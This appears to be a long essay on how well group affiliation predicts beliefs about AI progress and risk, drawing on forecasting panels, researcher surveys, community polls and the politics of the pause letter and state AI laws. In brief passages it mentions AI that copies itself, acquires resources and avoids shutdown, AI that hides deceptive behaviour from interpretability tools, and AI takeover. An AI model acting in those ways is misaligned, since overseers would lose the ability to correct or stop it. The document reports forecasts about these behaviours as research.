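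Whether forecasters were experts made more difference than their kind of expertise. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Murphy and colleagues measured this gap as a Cliff's delta of 0.29. This means that if we pick one expert and one member of the public at random, the probability that the expert's forecast is higher is 29 percentage points greater than the probability that it is lower. The difference is clear, but many members of the public still gave higher forecasts than many experts.

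Superforecasters' predictions were statistically indistinguishable from experts' on 69% of the forecasts, and superforecasters expected less progress on 26%. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%.

A survey run from October 2025 to February 2026 compared economists with AI experts in more detail. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 economists gave on average a 61% chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and 52 AI industry and policy experts gave 62%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in the working paper of the same name, found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they expected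 different rates of progress.

Economists and the public differed much more on policy than in their forecasts of AI progress. The public's 59% for moderate or rapid progress was close to the economists' figure, but 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Knowing that someone is an economist therefore helps much in predicting whether they support a job guarantee, but hardly at all in predicting how fast they expect AI to improve.

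### The later waves

People with very different views of AI can make the same forecast. In the fourth wave, from late 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar numbers for the growth of AI companies and data centres. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes deep disagreement in their written reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and rapid construction to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without requiring more staff. A study that compared only the numbers would therefore find no difference between an accelerationist and a critic of the industry who gave the same forecast.

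Forecasts that people agree on can also be wrong. In that wave, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

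| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Among individual participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. One level is more than the whole gap between experts and the public, so the forecasts of that 74% were not necessarily stable.

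In the same wave, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster said 2047.

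The year 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not the date by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying the two medians gives a chance of AGI of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

On a nearer-term question, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. The question was when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. So whether experts or superforecasters expect faster progress depends on the question.

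The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts gave a median 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, and told panelists how fast to assume AI would develop.

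| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median forecast for 2100 is five times as high with the assumption about progress as without it. Two experts who disagree only about how quickly AI will improve may therefore sound as though they belong to different groups when they talk about danger.

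Murphy and colleagues planned to search the forecasts for "schools of thought", meaning clusters of people who answer many questions similarly. This would be the most useful analysis for judging worldview groups, especially if they also checked whether the schools match people's employers or funders. The institute's summaries of the eighth and ninth waves still compare experts, superforecasters and the public, and contain no results on schools of thought.

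### The dispute over the three scenarios

One question from the first wave led to a dispute over what the panel had predicted. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

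Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure he will win the election.

A panelist who reasons carefully would forecast the share of votes for "rapid" by multiplying the chance of each outcome by the share expected to choose "rapid" in that outcome, then adding the results. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% to choose it if it doesn't, because people will judge the same events differently. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%, so a 23% forecast is compatible with a 10% chance. The two numbers must be equal only if the panelist expects the whole panel to agree in every case.

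Connacher Murphy defended the original presentation in a reply to Bouchard, arguing that questions about the general state of AI have no official answer and that letting the panel settle them later allows the institute to pay prizes for accuracy. Murphy agreed that the report should make clear that the scenarios were only the best match out of three. By early December 2025 the institute had gone further and reworded the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

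Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes considerable progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a song that listeners would judge as good as a major label's. Panelists could not choose a future in which AI barely improves, so the list may have led them to treat that much progress as the minimum. Murphy replied that someone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, that panelists could understand this, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true.

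The correction matters for anyone who quotes the 23%, but it has little effect on the comparison between professions, because every profession answered the same question. The objection about the scenarios could affect that comparison more. If a list of options pulls everyone towards the same numbers, groups look more alike than they are. Murphy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the background figures they show to all panelists may make forecasts less independent of one another. Some of the agreement between economists and computer scientists could come from seeing the same figures.

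### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute published the study in March 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented it in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

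The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 participants, 11 sceptical and 11 concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned participants were all such experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts.

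| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
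| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups moved slightly closer, partly for reasons other than the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

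Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but differed over how long AI would take to far surpass human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for forecasting.

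The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a fairly informative crux, a person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event by 2030 at 20%. If the event happens, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 25% if the person is consistent. Even the lower estimate is about fifty times the median sceptic's.

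One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if evaluators found this, because they wanted demonstrations, and the concerned group would be reassured if they did not. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

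Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though it could also mean that people defer to their group. Either way, beliefs about AI risk depend partly on whom people trust, which is a reason to expect affiliation to predict those beliefs.

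### Why choosing people by belief produces a large gap

The institute chose the participants for their disagreement on this question, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not show how well affiliation predicts belief. If 1,000 people's worry about AI followed a bell curve, with no groups among them, a researcher who picked the 100 most worried and the 100 least worried would find their averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Group membership would explain about 95% of the variance in worry among those 200 people, but almost none if the researcher had instead divided all 1,000 at random.

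The institute had good reason to choose people this way, because it wanted to understand a disagreement rather than measure how common it was. Its other questions are a fairer test of how well group membership predicts beliefs. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, so knowing that a participant feared an existential catastrophe would not have helped predict their answer to that question. But it would have allowed a good guess about when they expected AI to overtake humans as the main force in the world, because the groups' median answers were 405 years apart.

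It is also unclear which affiliation the gap is associated with, because the concerned participants differed from the sceptics in expertise and social network as well as in opinion. Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates of danger than experts do. In the 2026 survey, they thought a major harmful event was more likely than the experts did, though that event was far smaller than an existential catastrophe.

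Rosenberg and colleagues report that in an earlier tournament, held in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments but disagreed about extinction. This suggests that groups disagree more about larger events, so short-term forecasts may understate how much worldview groups differ, and extinction forecasts may overstate it.

Track records do not yet show which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall.

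The word "sceptic" also makes that group sound more relaxed about AI risk than it was. One member wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. At least some members, then, did not oppose safety measures, despite the label.

### Differences inside AI safety

The concerned participants disagreed among themselves about which dangers were most likely. Older studies of AI safety found the same. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, 56% of those invited. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, a war or deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably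 about which was most likely, and most were unsure of their own answers.

In 2024 Euan McLean published interviews with 17 AI safety experts for FAR AI, a safety research organisation. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but McLean heard more disagreement with this standard view than expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common such disagreement is.

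The survey came out before ChatGPT, and neither study covers most of the people who have joined the field since 2023. Both studies still support the conclusion, which probably holds today, that belonging to the AI safety field is good evidence that someone takes catastrophe seriously but much weaker evidence of which catastrophe they have in mind.

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI ethics researchers or accelerationists in a comparable way. AI safety may therefore look more divided than the other groups only because researchers have asked its members more questions.

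### Same affiliation, opposite views

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement on extinction, while Yann LeCun thinks such warnings are overblown. Their profession, co-authors and prizes don't explain the difference. All three are neural network researchers who wrote a review of the field together in 2015 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on it. Their employers don't neatly explain the difference either, since LeCun spent years at Meta, but Hinton worked at Google for a decade before speaking out.

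Their shared background predicts some of their beliefs. All three thought neural networks would work when many other scientists doubted it. But their background predicts much less about what they expect from systems more capable than any they have built, and their past research gives no direct evidence about those systems.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

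Coxon and Hubinger both took the risk of extinction seriously, as a reader might have guessed from their employer, but they disagreed about whether to work there. Their disagreement resembles the older quarrel about Anthropic between the two wings of AI safety, except that this one was among the company's own staff.

### Framing and wording

Each of these surveys depends on its designers' view of which questions matter. The adversarial collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. As in Field's survey, such a question can make a researcher who worries mainly about discrimination and poverty look like someone who expects AI to do no harm.

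When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over a longer period, the gap between the two groups shrank from about 20 percentage points to 10. Part of the original gap therefore came from how narrowly the first question defined harm and how short a period it covered. The 2026 survey covered a broader set of risks, including cybercrime and the decline of democracies. But its question about a harmful event counted only events that caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which would exclude a biased hiring system that denied jobs to many people one at a time.

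Forecasts of the same event can depend on how the question is worded. Bouchard points to a 2023 survey in which the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This difference is far larger than the one between the sceptics and the concerned participants, so comparing two groups is meaningless if they answered in different formats.

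Bouchard also mentioned a survey by another organisation, AI Impacts, in which the median date for human-level AI moved by 69 years when the question referred to "occupations" instead of "tasks". Murphy replied that the two words do not obviously mean the same thing, and that the extinction result reflects the special difficulty of estimating very small probabilities. Murphy accepted that framing affects every survey but described the panel as a "portfolio of questions" in which no single question has to satisfy everybody. The institute is also testing how much its wording changes the answers.

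Asking a range of questions helps only if people with different worldviews help choose them. The panel has some safeguards, since its academic co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, and panelists can suggest topics. But Open Philanthropy was one of its funders, and people with effective altruist ties were twice as common among those who replied as among those the institute first planned to invite. The institute could test whether this matters by recording ties to AI ethics and accelerationism, as it already does for effective altruism, and comparing the three groups' forecasts on questions each group helped write.

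## How accurately people guess a group's views

Even when affiliation predicts a belief, people can misjudge how well it does so. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a pause in AI training. Someone who guesses "supports" for every member of the first group and "opposes" for every member of the second will be right 60% of the time. But if they think the true figures are 90% and 10%, they will expect to be right 90% of the time.

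To measure this mistake, researchers would have to ask people to guess both groups' views and compare the guesses with members' own answers. Surveys in AI have mostly asked people to guess the views of their own group, so they show how well people know their colleagues. Guesses about a rival group are probably less accurate, but nobody seems to have measured them.

### Language researchers

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed with each of 32 statements, and then what share of the field's active researchers would agree. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five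 ranges, such as 60–80%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | +22 |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | −14 |
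| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% | −2 |
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% | 57% | −2 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | −14 |
| Ethics can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% | −15 |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | −23 |

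Individual guesses were poor. Respondents who felt completely confident missed by 20.9 percentage points on average, and those who felt slightly confident, the most accurate group, missed by 18.5. Someone who chose the middle range for all 32 statements would have missed by only about 16 points.

The average guesses in the table all lie between 36% and 65%, although actual agreement ranges from 17% to 88%. Guesses from people who have no idea tend to pull the average towards the middle. For example, if half of respondents correctly choose 80–100% and the other half guess 50% on average, the overall average is 70%. This makes people seem to misjudge lopsided opinions and understand evenly divided ones, so the near-perfect guess about whether models could understand language may be partly luck.

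Uncertainty doesn't explain every error. Half of respondents thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought it would require built-in assumptions designed by experts. The average guesses were 12 to 19 percentage points too low. Unsure respondents guessing near 50% could not have caused this, because actual agreement was already about 50%. Respondents seem to have overestimated their field's faith in scale.

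The sample could account for some of the other errors. Respondents guessed the views of all active researchers, but 73% of those who answered were academics and 58% lived in the United States, so their own answers may not match the field's. However, 68% of the respondents in industry and 85% of those in academia agreed with drawing more on other disciplines. Both figures are well above the average guess of 53%, so a different mix of employers would not have removed that error. The survey also closed months before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence of what the field thinks about scale today.

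People can also guess their peers' views accurately, at least on average. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey in which experts estimated what share of citizens would believe in digital minds (computers that can have experiences) ten years after the first one was created. Experts in AI research and policy gave a median answer of 57.5%, and their average guess of that median was 53.9%. Among forecasters, and among a group of philosophers and scientists, the average guess was also within 6.5 points of the group's median. But all three medians were between 57% and 66%, close enough to the middle that cautious guesses would have done well.

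### Effective altruists and alignment researchers

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and the alignment researchers had to have current grant funding. Both groups rated statements on a five-point scale, first giving their own views and then guessing how their community as a whole would respond.

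The effective altruists expected their community to rate AI risk and existential risk in general as the most promising causes. They predicted an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. Respondents gave higher ratings to global health and animal welfare. The effective altruists also expected more than 40% of the community to welcome its shift towards longtermism, but only 25% to 30% did.

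*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most alignment researchers rejected the statement that progress in AI capabilities and progress in alignment are mutually exclusive, and also the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities. They had predicted that their colleagues would see the two kinds of progress as incompatible. Most also did not expect AGI within five years, but thought that most of their colleagues did.

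The same researchers accurately predicted which kinds of alignment research their colleagues would find promising. Testing models and studying their internal workings ranked first, and theoretical work ranked last. The predictions were probably accurate because researchers can see what others publish and apply for, whereas people may work together for years without discussing whether alignment research speeds up AI.

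The result for effective altruists is the more disputed of the two. A researcher on the EA Survey, a larger regular survey of the movement, objected that its results differ. Across the whole movement, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare was well behind both. The most engaged members, including more than 500 who worked for effective altruist organisations, put AI risk and biosecurity first. If that is right, AE Studio's sample did not represent the engaged members well.

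AE Studio replied that nearly everyone in its sample was highly engaged, because of the five-hour rule. It also pointed out that its respondents rated how promising each cause was, while EA Survey respondents rated how much priority each cause should get when resources are divided. People can rate every cause as very promising even though only one can get most of the money. The critic answered that "promising" may suggest something new and undeveloped, and that the EA Survey had more highly engaged respondents than AE Studio did. AE Studio conceded that the EA Survey's results were a better basis for decisions about priorities.

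Later data support the critic. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found AI risks and global health tied for first place in about 1,850 responses. About 35% called AI risks a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and 21% for animal welfare. Engagement was "by far the strongest predictor" of people's priorities, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. So AE Studio's respondents may have been roughly right about how their community ranks AI risk but unusual in how they ranked it themselves.

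Respondents to AE Studio's survey of effective altruists probably overestimated how strongly the community feels about AI risk. They predicted an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. AE Studio meant the survey for people who do not do technical alignment work, although respondents were predicting the views of the whole community. Leaving out alignment researchers would lower the actual average. Even if all the missing people had rated AI risk 5, however, they would have to make up about half of the community to raise the average to 4.43.

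The alignment sample has a similar weakness. One respondent had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and took part mainly so that the $40 would go to it. The programme became the most popular choice of charity. The same respondent found that about 55% of the researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. A guess of 60% would therefore be too high or too low depending on who counts as an alignment researcher.

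### Who speaks for the alignment community

Two years later, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026) compared the views of prominent researchers with those of ordinary forum readers. The polls were run by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh put 14 questions to a panel of 14 researchers, then opened the same questions and one more to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. They explained that people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood.

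CaML received 1,444 votes from readers and scored the answers from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Readers and the panel differed most on whether extra work on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, is more important than extra work on existential risks, with readers averaging −1.2 and the panel +1.2. Most readers (84%) agreed that deceptive AIs could hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings, while the panel was close to neutral at +0.4.

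Howie Lempel criticized the panel's makeup in the comments. By his count, about five of the 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or AI sentience, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. He doubted anyone would say that nearly half of core alignment researchers work on such subjects, and thought the warning about this should not have come at the end of the post. CaML agreed that the point was fair and offered to move the warning to the top.

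These seven people could account for the whole gap between the panel and the forum readers. If they averaged +3.6 on the s-risk question and the other seven averaged −1.2, the same as the forum readers, the panel's average would still be +1.2. The readers aren't a neutral benchmark either, since they chose to answer polls on an effective altruist forum.

CaML's polls don't measure how accurately people guess a group's views, because CaML did not ask anyone to guess. They do show how misjudgement could arise, since a reader who took the panel for a cross-section of alignment researchers would misjudge those researchers' views. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* made a similar complaint about another poll, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain cluster of ideas, and had given them memos defending those ideas before polling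 them. The commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

### Stereotypes of AI safety and AI ethics

People may rely on a stereotype when they guess the views of a group they don't belong to. In the 2024 version of their paper against a two-sided view of the AI debate, Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes they think people use, but stress that they don't endorse them.

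| | Stereotype of AI ethics | Stereotype of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Social harms such as bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers | Human extinction |
| Root of the problem | Society | Technology |
| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Role of developers | They have great influence over AI's effects and should answer for them | They have some influence, but geopolitics and competition partly decide the outcome |
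| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects both | Is motivated by both |

They find several real differences behind these stereotypes, besides the disagreement over whether anyone will build AI that nobody can control. AI safety research mainly reflects utilitarian values, which give equal weight to everyone's interests, including those of future generations. AI ethics gives priority to people who already bear most of the burdens. It grew out of research into algorithmic bias and social studies of science, while AI safety grew out of older work on controlling machines.

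Bristow and colleagues list more common ground between the two communities than the stereotypes suggest. Both want stronger regulation and input from many disciplines, and both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for some of the harm. Both also seem to fear that design flaws built into AI now will be hard to reverse later. The researchers add that many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype, and that both sides of the argument about uncontrollable AI include people from the political left and right.

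Bristow and colleagues base this account on essays, news articles and social media posts, not on measurements. They withhold some references because the topic is sensitive, so readers cannot check every example. They don't report how many members of either community hold each view, or how many outsiders believe the stereotypes. Their list of differences between the communities partly matches the stereotypes. For example, they describe AI safety as looking for technical solutions and AI ethics as focused on present social harm. If they are right, the stereotypes are exaggerations of real tendencies.

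In a fair test, people in both communities would rate a list of statements and guess how the other community would rate them. The closest thing so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But its participants spent eight weeks in discussion with the other side, which few people who argue about AI online do.

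### Why guesses go wrong

Vocal members may seem typical because they are the ones people hear. In a survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, 18% routinely posted about their field on Twitter, while 58% followed it there without posting much. Critics used Twitter to attack a rule that restricted authors from publicising papers under review. On average, respondents guessed that 51% of researchers supported the rule, when 63% did. Michael and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in who posts affected these guesses. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the views of those who post with those of people who only read.

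Something similar may happen in the wider debate about AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. They argue that a few powerful voices dominate public discussion and give extreme promises and threats more prominence than most researchers would.

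That survey did not ask what the public believes about researchers, so it doesn't show that anyone has misjudged them. It also asked only about people's top worry, leaving out their other worries. Most experts in Field's survey thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many of them might still have named misinformation first. AI Impacts' *FAQ* criticises the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues had criticised. They report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, a rate of 4.3%.

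Funding can also make some views more visible than others. AE Studio noticed that the causes with the most funding matched effective altruists' predictions of the community's priorities better than the priorities they reported for themselves. It suggested that people had inferred the community's priorities from those of large funders such as Open Philanthropy.

People who doubt the apparent consensus may keep quiet, which makes it look stronger than it is. Bristow and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, where people are afraid to speak up because each feels like the only one who thinks differently. It might explain why the average guess of the share of language researchers who considered most work in their field scientifically dubious was 48%, when the actual share was 67%. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less likely to voice such views in public, but also that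 people may hear these views and wrongly dismiss them as unrepresentative. An anonymous survey asking whether respondents had ever stated their opinion publicly could help separate the two explanations.

Opponents have a reason to quote the most extreme members of a group. Bristow and colleagues cite complaints from both sides, including that some people in AI safety dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues" and that some in AI ethics called fears of extinction pseudo-religious. Someone who knows a community only through its critics will mostly see remarks like these. Even people who aren't hostile to a group remember it for what sets it apart, as they remember Florida for its elderly residents. Fear of extinction sets AI safety apart, so outsiders may overlook its members' other worries.

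Some people may assume that others think as they do. The 2022 forecasting tournament paid participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Most participants thought extinction this century unlikely, so people with low estimates could have predicted the others well just by assuming agreement. The result could also mean that people who are good at judging what others think are less easily alarmed.

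Bristow and colleagues also draw on research into political conflict, where "ideological sorting" means that people's opinions come to line up with their membership of opposing groups. Strong sorting makes stereotyping easier and leaves less room for people with mixed views. The same thing may happen among people who work on AI, but this is an inference. There are far fewer of them than there are supporters of a political party, and many have worked for the same companies, which should help them judge one another more accurately. But researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom write papers together, so many may know the other community mainly from what they read online.

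## Alliances across groups and changes of mind

Even an accurate picture of every worldview group could lead to wrong guesses about what a particular person believes. People from different groups sign the same letters and support the same bills, often for different reasons. People also change their minds, sometimes while keeping the same friends and colleagues.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

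In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its warning about "digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control could suggest that everyone who signed feared an AI takeover. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, made up of the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They received 37 replies and interviewed 21 signatories.

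Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe, although Struckman and Kupiec give no exact share. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names to give the letter public impact. Others hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious or to push regulators to act.

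Their worries ranged from misinformation and fraud to job losses and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the low pay and poor treatment of the people who moderate online content. James Koppel, a software specialist, worried most about extinction, and thought that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful AI. They all thought that AI was developing too fast and that the market alone could not be trusted with it.

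Winfield's complaint is typical of AI ethics, yet many people in that community opposed the letter. Bristow and colleagues describe researchers who criticised it for dwelling on speculative risks while ignoring harm the industry was already causing. Their criticism also casts doubt on the claim in *Mind the Gap!* that both communities broadly supported the pause. People might have expected Winfield to refuse to sign because of his complaint, or assumed from his signature that he feared extinction.

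The sample is small, and the institute had personally approached hundreds of experts before publication, so early signatories may differ from the 50,000 people who had signed within two months. People also have worries besides their main one, so a summary in Wired, quoted by MIT News, that "relatively few" signatories were worried about a looming threat to humanity may overstate the case. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, talked to the students mostly about propaganda and careless engineering, but a month later he signed the statement on extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

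That statement was only 22 words long because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Sam Altman signed this warning about extinction, though he had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, according to Fortune (2023). Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from, by contrast, had signed the pause letter without expecting an apocalypse.

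### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, championed by Senator Ted Cruz, to President Trump's main budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and that David Sacks supported it from the White House. Supporters argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in competing with China. Altman told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, according to PBS.

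Justen calls the opposition a "horseshoe coalition" because it joined the far ends of left and right. Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were on the same side as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Hawley promised on Bannon's podcast to get the moratorium removed.

Most of the reasons in the table come from Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Cantwell's comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and Warren's comes from a letter she wrote with Markey when the idea of a moratorium returned later in the year.

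| Opponent | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Angela Paxton, Republican state senator in Texas | It would undo a new Texas law that protects children |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | It violates states' rights |
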